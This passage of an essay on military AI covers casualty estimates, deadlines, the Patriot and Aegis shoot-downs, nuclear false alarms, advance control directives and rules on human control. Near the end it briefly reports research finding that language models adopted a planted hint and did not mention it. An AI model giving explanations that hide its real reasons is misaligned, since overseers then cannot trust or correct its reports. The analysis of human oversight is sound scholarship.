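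Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, adds that the software continues a longer trend towards turning legal judgements into numbers. Casualty cut-off values are one example. Once an army has set a cut-off of 30, an estimate of 12 deaths may look modest to a commander who would otherwise have hesitated. This is plausible, because people in laboratory tasks anchor on the first answer they see. But no public experiment seems to have tested whether commanders anchor on a casualty figure when they approve a strike.

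### The case for explicit estimates

Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that supporters of military AI expect it to make operations more accurate and improve compliance with the law. Devitt (2022) is mostly concerned about the harm these systems can do to their operators, but agrees that teams of humans and AI could make compliance easier if militaries set them up well. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI is already making the law of targeting more mechanical and more objective.

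Explicit estimates could make commanders more consistent. If ten commanders consider the Monday strike without an estimate, some may imagine 5 deaths and others 50, so they may disagree because they are assuming different facts. If they all see an estimate of 36 and the reasons it might be wrong, they may still disagree, but about the legal question of whether 36 deaths are excessive.

Reviewers can also check a written estimate, whereas a commander's private impression is as hard to inspect as any software. Suppose staff record a prediction of 100 civilian deaths in total over 50 strikes, and investigators later count 300. Without that record, nobody could discover the error. The law forbids judging the individual strikes by hindsight, so the count alone does not make them unlawful. But a reasonable commander who knew about the error could no longer use the model without correcting it.

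Numbers can also expose a change in policy. A Washington Post investigation, cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that the Israeli military had raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept per Hamas operative from one to 15. Critics can challenge a change like that because it is so definite. Consistency is not enough, though, since an army that applied a limit of 15 to every strike would be perfectly consistent. There is also no good evidence yet that estimates make commanders more consistent or that reviewers use them.

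The two sides agree on more than it seems. Dorsey's later article, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), recommends that militaries compare the harm they predicted with the harm they later find, using the same measures for both, which requires explicit estimates. Dorsey opposes letting a number replace the judgement of whether harm is excessive.

In practice, armies may find it hard to use software only to estimate harm. *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that AI suits proportionality particularly well because both build on cost-benefit analysis. An army that already has a number for the harm will be tempted to add one for the advantage and let software compare them. A better record would contain the estimate, its range, the alternatives the commander rejected and a sentence in the commander's own words on why the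 remaining harm was acceptable. A reviewer could test most of that against the evidence, and would know that the last sentence was the commander's judgement.

### What a deadline does to the weighing

Suppose the launchers arrive on Monday night and the group will fire in 20 minutes at troops who have already reached the river. The commander can no longer wait until 11 a.m. The aircraft with the smaller weapon is 40 minutes away, and a warning would give the group time to fire first. The only options left are to drop the large bomb, which is still estimated to cause 36 deaths, or to do nothing.

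The deadline has therefore changed what the commander is weighing as well as the time available to weigh it. The law allows for this by requiring only feasible precautions, but it still prohibits excessive harm. If 36 deaths would be excessive even to protect those troops, the commander has to let the group fire.

Faster software can give the commander more time to think. If staff need 10 minutes to estimate the casualties by hand, the commander has 10 minutes left. If software does it in 10 seconds, the commander has almost 20. But the benefit disappears if the army responds by allowing only five minutes per strike, because the commander still needs time to consider whether the brigade can pull back from the river, or whether the source who reported the launchers is reliable.

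Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, one commander would have 3.6 seconds to weigh each target, and a hundred commanders sharing the work would have six minutes per target. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that such a pace could gradually change the legal standard. If most armies work that fast, a check that takes an hour may no longer seem "feasible", and a reasonable commander may come to mean one who keeps up. They defend the delays that military planners call friction, because people use that time to verify facts and question them. They are warning about a future change and don't show that courts have begun to accept it. But if an army chooses to work this fast, it has a weak case for using the lack of time as an excuse.

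Commanders who can't keep up may still get the blame. Devitt, whose conditions for blame resemble those of Sterz and colleagues, calls good soldiers in impossible positions "cooked" apples rather than bad ones. Someone with 3.6 seconds per target would understand very little about each target, however good the on-screen explanation.

Waiting is sometimes possible even under fire. In 2010, the US pilot Houston Cantwell was escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan when fighters attacked it from buildings in a town. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that bombing the buildings would have been lawful, but he and his wingman held back because they feared for the people nearby. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. The ICRC notes that militaries recognise such "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

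Waiting can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told the magazine that restrictive rules had once made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result. Cantwell could wait because the attackers were doing the convoy little damage and a gunship was nearby. The gunship's arrival time would probably be the most useful information to show a commander in that position.

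## Air defence and nuclear warning, where the deadline cannot be moved

Cantwell could wait 15 minutes for a gunship, but an air-defence crew usually cannot wait, because the incoming missile's flight time sets the deadline. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operated the Patriot, a system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and shoots them down. They twice mistook allied aircraft for Iraqi missiles and fired at them, killing three airmen.

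### A Tornado and a Hornet

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of a Patriot battery were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

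According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software relied on the flight path and the missing IFF reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

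The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. In the inquiry's view, if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The American investigation found that the crew had followed their rules and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

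A faithful explanation of the symbol might have read "descending towards the battery, no IFF reply". That was true of the Tornado, just as "long tube on vehicle bed" is true of the pipe truck. A message saying that the battery lacked one set of codes, and how many seconds remained before the crew had to fire, would have been more useful and just as quick to read. A crew that knew it could safely wait another 20 seconds might have seen the label change.

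On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official findings. One battery reported the jet as a missile to a command centre, which labelled it as one. Seconds later, another battery also identified the jet as a missile, and concluded that it was aimed at the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch. The official summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile.

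The Army had by then introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. At least three groups of people took part in this decision, and their agreement made the mistake more convincing. But the two batteries observed the same aircraft with the same kind of system, so the second report was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

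The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine did any damage. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. An operator about to fire needs the 18% figure, because it covers the cases in which the system reports a target.

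The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it looked. The Board reported that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. If one friendly flight in 50 had failed to reply, there would have been 820 silent friendly flights and nine missiles. Judged on silence alone, a track that didn't reply would have been a friendly aircraft about 99% of the time. The flight path ruled out most of those aircraft, but not the Tornado. As with the database entry at Minab, feature attribution would have given the missing reply a high score without showing how reliable that evidence was.

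The Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not situations where many friendly aircraft were flying, and recommended giving operators more control. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships, to see what happens when a service gives operators more control. Both systems have modes ranging from manual identification to automatic firing that a person can only halt.

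The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, even when the system could do it alone. In some of the Patriot incidents, however, Kahn and colleagues report that the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent 35 years working with Patriot, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

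The Navy's approach has failed too. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels and had received warnings of an attack. A simple altitude reading needs no explanation, but the crew still got it wrong under stress.

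In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two F/A-18s returning to an American aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and that IFF had been failing for weeks. Observers on the ship thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The Navy's investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the link and IFF were working. An "IFF unreliable" warning on the screen might have helped, although the crew might have stopped noticing it after several weeks.

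*Machine Failing (2024)*, which studies both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses, attributes them to a disconnect between the people who use military software and those who write it. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran, and crews couldn't have fixed this by watching the screen more closely. Specialists had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long.

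These accidents still happen. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026 (Toropin, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, 2026).

### Minutes saved and minutes spent

Nuclear powers use satellites and radars to watch for missile launches. In the half-hour or less before a missile lands, officers must assess the alarm and leaders must decide whether to respond. Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to interpret the sensor data faster and with fewer errors, giving leaders more time to decide.

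Amoroso and colleagues call this an illusion for three reasons. A system's average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular alarm is one of its rare mistakes. Some inputs fool classifiers but would not fool a person, so the system may make mistakes that officers don't expect. And the model is hard to interpret, so officers need time to understand the reasons for an alarm. With so much at stake, they would have to check every alarm, which could use up the minutes that AI had saved.

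Amoroso and colleagues give no figures, but the argument is easy to put as a time budget. If F is the flight time, d the time to detect and assess a launch, c the time to check the result and o the time to send and carry out orders, leaders have

L = F − d − c − o

They gain time only if AI reduces d by more than it increases c. The minutes below are invented.

| | Without AI | AI, same checks | AI, longer checks | AI, longest checks |
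|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and assess | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Check the result | 4 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Send and carry out orders | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Left for leaders | 10 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

AI saves five minutes of assessment in each case, but leaders have more time only if the extra checks take less than five minutes. An explanation could shorten those checks by several minutes if it points to one doubtful sensor, or lengthen them by several minutes if it is a page of scores.

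The argument holds only if officers take longer to check AI alarms than ordinary ones. This seems likely at first, when nobody knows how the new system fails, but less so after years of exercises. Some checks also can't finish any sooner with AI. A ground radar can't see a missile until it rises above the horizon. If that happens 12 minutes after launch, a satellite alarm at minute 3 instead of minute 8 doesn't make the radar's confirmation come any sooner.

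But those five minutes may still be useful. While staff wait for the radar, they can wake the leaders, connect their advisers and look for an innocent cause, so some of the steps in the table could overlap. AI might also do part of the checking, for instance by comparing the alarm with records of past sensor faults. Amoroso and colleagues agree that giving leaders more time is extremely important, and doubt only that AI can do it. Exercises that measured checking times with and without AI would be the best way to find out whether it can.

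A missile's flight time is fixed, but the deadline for a decision depends partly on policy. A country that wants to launch its missiles before the enemy can destroy them has to decide within minutes. If it has submarines that would survive the attack, it could wait to see whether any warheads arrive, and so avoid retaliating against a false alarm. But if the attack is real, waiting might allow it to destroy the country's land-based missiles and kill its leaders.

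### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Let q be the expected number of attacks per year, s the share of attacks that the detector catches and f the number of false alarms per year. The chance that an alarm is real is

qs / (qs + f)

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack happens once every 1,000 years on average and that the detector catches 99% of attacks. Suppose also that it examines 10,000 harmless events a year, such as civilian rocket launches and reflections of sunlight.

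| Harmless events misread | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 a year | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 years | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 years | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 years | 50% |

Even if a detector misread only one harmless event in a million, about ten of every 11 alarms would be false. The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on q, which nobody knows. In a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that week at 10%. Even with the worst detector in the table, an alarm would then be real more than 80% of the time. But if the 10% estimate is too high, the 80% figure is too high as well. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were also expecting attacks when they shot down aircraft that were not attacking them.

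An explanation can change these odds only if it is more or less likely to appear with a real attack than with a false alarm. The rationale "heat signature consistent with a missile launch" would probably appear with both, since the heat signature set off the alarm. It would not change the 9%, however convincing it sounded.

Suppose a separate radar detects 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. Its confirmation would multiply the odds of a real attack by 0.95 / 0.001 = 950, raising the probability from 9% to about 99%. This calculation holds only if the radar and the satellite fail for different reasons, which was not true of the two Patriot batteries that tracked the same jet.

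Explanations are probably better at exposing a false alarm than at confirming an attack. An explanation might show that the alarm is based only on data from one satellite viewing sunlit clouds. If that pattern accompanies half of all false alarms but only one real attack in 100, finding it cuts the chance of a real attack from 9% to about 0.2%, which would give officers a strong reason to wait for the radar. But the explanation would have to be faithful, and someone would need to have studied that kind of fault beforehand.

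### Deciding before the engagement

When there isn't enough time to check a recommendation, a commander can decide in advance what the system may do. Militaries have long done this through rules of engagement. Crews on Aegis ships can also activate settings, called doctrines by the Navy, that automatically identify or engage tracks meeting certain criteria. Limits can also be geographic. After the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Amoroso and colleagues cite the Red Cross's view that control over autonomous weapons requires limits on the duration, scope and scale of their use.

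Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes putting such decisions into an "advance control directive". The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Before a deployment, a commander would sign a document that describes:

- the system and its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and missions it is approved for
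- the legal obligations and the commander's own goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for each function
- safety procedures, and the records to keep for a later review

Devitt wrote this for autonomous weapons, and argues only that such a weapon should have a directive if its use is justified. But a Patriot system whose crew had one minute to decide and instructions to trust the software was not very different from an autonomous weapon.

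The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, using simulations of the system. For a fast system, they would slow the simulation down until people could follow and discuss each decision. Devitt adds a condition from medical law, where a patient's consent may be invalid if doctors gave misleading information. Similarly, a commander who received only part of the relevant information could not be morally responsible for what the system later did.

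In the minute before firing, nobody can do much with the counterfactual "this track would be labelled an aircraft if it replied to IFF", but a team with a week to prepare could use it to look for friendly flights that the software would label as missiles. They could simulate aircraft descending towards each base with IFF off, see which ones triggered the missile symbol, and use feature attribution to find out why. They could then narrow the criteria to missiles that Iraq had, move the flight path or load the missing codes. These checks would take much longer than a minute, but the team would do them before anyone had to decide whether to fire.

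It matters more that an explanation is faithful to how the software works when a commander uses it to approve the criteria for classifying tracks. A wrong explanation could then lead the commander to approve bad criteria for every crew, whereas a plausible but wrong explanation of a single track may mislead one crew.

Rehearsal also requires many trials. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights, the Army would need about 61,500 simulated flights without a mistake. A computer can run that many, but the result would mean little if the IFF worked in all of them. Devitt describes a war-game tool that can add sensor errors, delays and lost messages, which would make the test much more realistic.

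A directive could also make it clearer who should answer for a mistake. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria and rules contributed to the Tornado's loss, but its published summary doesn't name anyone who approved them. It would be unfair to blame a crew for following their training, and investigators didn't. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy removed the ship's captain, and the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk the strike group had built up. A signed directive would have required someone to make that assessment beforehand.

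Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to give machines more freedom than Devitt does. The commander would state the mission's purpose and limits instead of listing approved actions, and the machine would work out how to achieve that purpose. Many Western armies command human subordinates this way. This approach could cope better with surprises, but it leaves more to the machine's interpretation, and Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the confusion of battle limits how well machines can apply a commander's intent.

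### What a directive cannot foresee

One objection is that nobody can know in advance which facts will matter. Devitt cites evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody discussed. An enemy trying to surprise the commander makes the problem worse. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions whose behaviour people can plan for.

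The Tornado case seems to support the objection, since people had set both the software's criteria and the rules of engagement in advance. But the main facts were foreseeable. Aircraft return to base every day, and training exercises had already shown that IFF was unreliable. The Gettysburg's equipment had also been failing for weeks. In both cases, the people in charge could have planned for a friendly aircraft that didn't reply.

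The exact combination of a hidden power failure, missing codes and communications gear still in transit would have been much harder to predict, but a directive doesn't have to list every cause. It could have covered the Tornado by requiring crews to wait until the last safe moment before firing at a single track whenever their battery had lost its link to headquarters or lacked any of the IFF codes.

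An enemy who learned of such a rule could jam the link and gain several seconds for a real missile, and a crew that waits has less time for a second shot if the first one misses. During a heavy missile attack, following the rule might cause more deaths than it prevented. Commanders would therefore need to revise it as the threat changed. In Iraq, the Army was still using settings designed for heavy missile attacks when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Its later fixes included satellite radio links and better classification software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*.

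The objection is much stronger for nuclear weapons. An air-defence directive covers a few kinds of engagement that crews can rehearse thousands of times. A directive that authorised a nuclear response would have to fit a political crisis that nobody has seen, and nobody could correct it after the first mistake. Amoroso and colleagues note that the major nuclear powers seem to agree that people must make this decision. A directive that only forbids launching in certain conditions is easier to defend. For example, a government could decide now never to launch on the evidence of a single type of sensor, whatever reasons the software gives. If the radar then failed during a real attack, the country could lose its land-based missiles because of this rule, but the rule would also prevent a launch in response to a false alarm caused by sunlit clouds.

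## Rules that require understandable AI, and the case against them

A government could impose that limit on its own forces without waiting for anyone else. More general rules on AI and human control take longer to agree on, but several exist or are under negotiation. Most require people to understand the systems they use, but none of the main texts guarantees enough time to do so.

### What the main texts require

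Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires weapons to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The weapon must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give clear feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions (quoted in Wood, 2026, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*).

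An operator can understand a weapon in this sense without seeing a reason for everything it does. For example, an operator who knows that a missile homes in on radar signals knows enough to keep it away from friendly radars. The directive covers only weapons, so software like Maven, which recommends targets for a person to approve, probably falls outside it.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. But the directive seems to still be in force. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent to Congress in June, treats it as current, as does Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), a July report on a bill that would put human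 oversight into federal law. ARI objects that nobody has defined "appropriate" and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons is stricter. It calls for a ban on weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the remaining weapons, it recommends that people be able to intervene in time, but it doesn't specify how much time they need.

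Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) applies to high-risk systems, which include software for emergency triage. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The article also requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias. But a nurse can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong recommendation, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often that happens.

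The Act applies to hospitals but exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes. The high-risk rules were due to apply to hospitals from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the rules, and governments have yet to decide whether they will be binding. The drafts behind that decision require "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Wood, this phrase replaced "meaningful human control", probably because some states thought the older term had become too political.

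In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) found that states were converging on many issues but insisted that the draft was only a basis for negotiating a treaty. By September, the text combined prohibitions with regulations and emphasised the human role in using force. Human Rights Watch welcomed this structure in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Like the US directive, these drafts cover autonomous weapons, so an army whose analysts approve every name on a machine's list could probably comply without changing anything.

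| Text | The person must be able to | The system must | Minimum time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgment | Be understandable to trained operators | None |
| ICRC position | Understand, predict and explain its effects | Allow timely intervention | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Interpret, override and stop it | Make this possible by design | None |
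| Geneva drafts | Exercise "context-appropriate" judgment and control | Still under negotiation | None agreed |

Only the ICRC position explicitly calls for an explanation, and that explanation concerns a weapon's effects rather than the reason for a single recommendation. Showing the analyst the reason for a recommendation would therefore not satisfy any of these texts by itself.

### How anyone could check

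An inspector could test the directive's requirement by describing situations to trained operators, asking what the weapon would do in each, and comparing their answers with its behaviour. Testing the ICRC's standard would similarly require comparing the effects that commanders predicted with those that followed. To test Article 14's requirement, a hospital could add recommendations it knows are wrong to the queue and count how many the staff reject.

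That last test could also show whether staff miss errors because they don't understand the system or because they don't have enough time. Suppose they catch 12 of 20 planted errors at their usual pace and 18 when they have twice as long. They evidently understand the system well enough to catch most of its errors, and better explanations would probably help them less than more time per case. But even a good test can't show compliance with a standard like "appropriate" until someone decides how many missed errors are acceptable.

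Outsiders would also need records, which may not exist. After reports that AI-enabled strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US government said it was not possible to determine whether its forces had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. An army that can't establish whether it used AI can't show that the operator understood the software.

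Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, object that the rules treat human control as a safeguard even though automation bias weakens it under pressure. Oliverio reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two smaller institutes. Nobody appeared for the Pentagon or a software company, so the warning was not tested against their account of how reviews work.

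Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other things, military systems are explainable and run at a speed and scale "within the cognitive capacities of users". The limit on speed comes close to requiring that users have enough time, but the report doesn't say how to measure those capacities.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision, and explainability standards that a system must meet before the Pentagon signs a contract. Anyone with the system's logs could check whether a decision met the minimum. But in the earlier example, the analyst needs five seconds just to read the display and another 17 to compare the pictures. The Israeli officer B. spent four times the proposed minimum on each name. Making people wait before they can press the button also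 doesn't make them think. In the alien puzzles, people under the timer left about a third of their suggested time unused.

Britain faces the same questions in building its Digital Targeting Web, a network linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons across its armed forces. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published on 3 November 2026, supports the network and expects it to speed up the choice of targets, but warns that its success depends partly on trust. Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), published ten days later, raises concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm.

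The missing records are the most practical of these problems. British policy promises human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Computer Weekly reported that the campaign group Drone Wars UK called this promise "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The group's director, Chris Cole, also said that faster targeting "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". That isn't inevitable, because faster casualty estimates can also give a commander more time to look for alternatives. But the ministry doesn't record civilian harm, so it can't show that Cole is wrong.

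### Wood's case against requiring explanations

Regulators could go further and let armed forces use an AI system only if it can explain its outputs. Wood (2024) argues against this condition in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, but not against explainable AI itself.

Wood begins with weapons that contain no AI. Some anti-tank munitions detect heavy vehicles by sound or vibration, and a ship's close-in gun fires at objects with a certain speed and heading. Crews need to predict when these weapons will work and when they will fail, and they can learn to do this in training without becoming engineers. Other weapons use AI simple enough to understand as it is. Some use opaque AI for tasks where there is little chance of a targeting mistake. Wood's example is an AI pilot in a fighter jet dogfight.

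The remaining case is opaque AI in tasks where mistakes are likely. If the weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. Wood thinks explanations beforehand are not much better, because the weapon's behaviour may depend on the angle of approach, the temperature and the light. A list of such factors would be either too long to use or too short to cover all the cases that matter.

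If a person does supervise the weapon, a poor explanation can mislead them. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software produced two heat maps for one picture of a dog. One showed the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, and they looked almost the same. An operator who saw only the husky map might well have found it convincing. A more detailed explanation could expose the problem, but few people could read it in combat, and understanding it might require a computer scientist's training.

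Even good explanations could do harm by making supervision look easy. Commanders may assume that someone who trained on one system can switch to another, or that any thoughtful person who reads a system's explanations will notice its mistakes. Wood fears that armies would treat explainability as a formality and then put less effort into training people with the particular system they will use.

Wood concludes that explanations mostly help the engineers who build a system or investigate its failures, while the people who use it need to be familiar with how it behaves. He compares these users to a soldier who handles a combat dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, but doubts that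 written instructions would help a stranger do so. For example, Buddy sniffs faster when he knows food is nearby and is trying to find it, but a stranger doesn't know how fast he normally sniffs.

The experiments support much of this. The health professionals in the simulated pandemic had no time to use the explanations, and written reasons often made people agree more with wrong advice. But the comparison with dogs works poorly for targeting software. A handler sees at once when the dog attacks the wrong person, whereas an analyst who seldom learns the result of a strike can't become as familiar with the software's mistakes. A software update can also change a system overnight and make some of the analyst's experience useless.

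Wood also draws too sharp a line between designers and users. Someone has to approve the criteria a system applies, such as the Patriot's criteria for missiles, and must understand them even if the crew at the screen has no time for explanations.

The argument also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false targets, even if they miss some real ones. But the officers in Gaza said the army lowered the threshold when it wanted more names. Wood defends the assumption in the later paper by arguing that people acting in bad faith would ignore any rule. But a rule can influence the many organisations that want to obey the law and also want more targets.

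### Control through limits set beforehand

If explanations don't give people control, control has to come from something else. In the 2026 paper, Wood argues that commanders can control even a weapon they can't recall by deciding in advance where, when and against what it may act. This is similar to Devitt's advance control directives, but Wood focuses more on what "control" means.

Wood gives the example of an office thermostat set to 72°F. A colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous visits, and the thermostat doesn't respond to that moral reason for a warmer room. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, this looks like a loss of meaningful control. Wood disagrees, because the thermostat is doing what its owner set it to do. The owner has control but has failed in a duty to the colleague. The same is true of a smart thermostat that cools the room because its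 owner is wearing a thick sweater.

This makes it harder for commanders to blame a machine for limits they chose badly. It also makes control less reassuring, because control in Wood's sense establishes who is responsible for a mistake but does little to prevent one. An army could be fully in control of a strike and still hit a school, as at Minab.

Wood then distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which a person offloads it. A missile fired at a radar that the commander chose seems clearly to extend the commander's will. Software that works out who counts as a militant, which is how the officers described Lavender, looks more like the second kind, even if someone approves each name. Wood accepts that an operator may have to press a button for every shot and still not understand the situation well enough to have meaningful control.

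### People give unreliable reasons too

Requiring AI to explain its recommendations may also hold it to a standard that people don't meet. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) collects evidence that people often don't know why they made a decision. In one experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They gave reasons such as liking the box, and none mentioned the word pair. In another, participants chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the experimenter sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. Participants noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and otherwise explained a choice they hadn't made.

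Kovite, a lawyer for the American Red Cross and the US Army Reserve, finds the same weakness in war. Before US forces struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and killed about 40 people, the aircraft's crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. A soldier on the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the people were therefore hostile, relying on the assumption the crew had asked him to check.

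Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was false, gave much better reasons. Five missiles made no sense as a first strike, the warning system was new, and ground radars showed nothing. But he also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite thinks that feeling probably decided the matter.

Kovite concludes that explainable AI might do better than people, because engineers could see its real reasons and correct them. That hope depended on research still under way in 2019. Language models have since turned out to share the human weakness of giving explanations that leave out real reasons. Barez and colleagues showed that models adopted a planted hint and usually didn't mention it.

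Petrov's reasons were useful even if he decided on instinct, because a colleague could have checked the radars, whereas the answer given to the Kunduz crew contained nothing they could check.

There are still good reasons to trust a person's account more than a machine's. Investigators can ask the soldier at Kunduz further questions, compare his answers with recordings and punish him if he was reckless. Someone who expects this has a reason to check before answering. Software can't be deterred in this way, although researchers can test it in ways they can't test people, for instance by running the same case a thousand times with one fact changed. Only the people who built, approved or used the software can be punished, and that is fair only if they could have known about the fault.

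People also share a sense of what matters. An analyst looking for launchers doesn't need to be told to care about a playground, and colleagues can often guess where a tired analyst will go wrong. Hardly anyone would guess that bare ground could make an AI classify a truck as a launcher. But people also share fears, which can mislead them. In Afghanistan in 2011, US soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men building a fighting position, and their commander authorised an air attack.

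A more serious difference is that every copy of a program makes the same mistakes. Suppose each analyst mistakes 5% of pipe trucks for launchers, and so does a classifier that every base uses. If two analysts err independently, both will be wrong about one truck in 400. Two copies of the classifier will both be wrong about one in 20, so the second copy adds nothing. The classifier's errors may also cluster. If bare ground causes them, it could mislabel all 200 pipe trucks in a desert province and none in a city, while analysts would mislabel about ten in either place.

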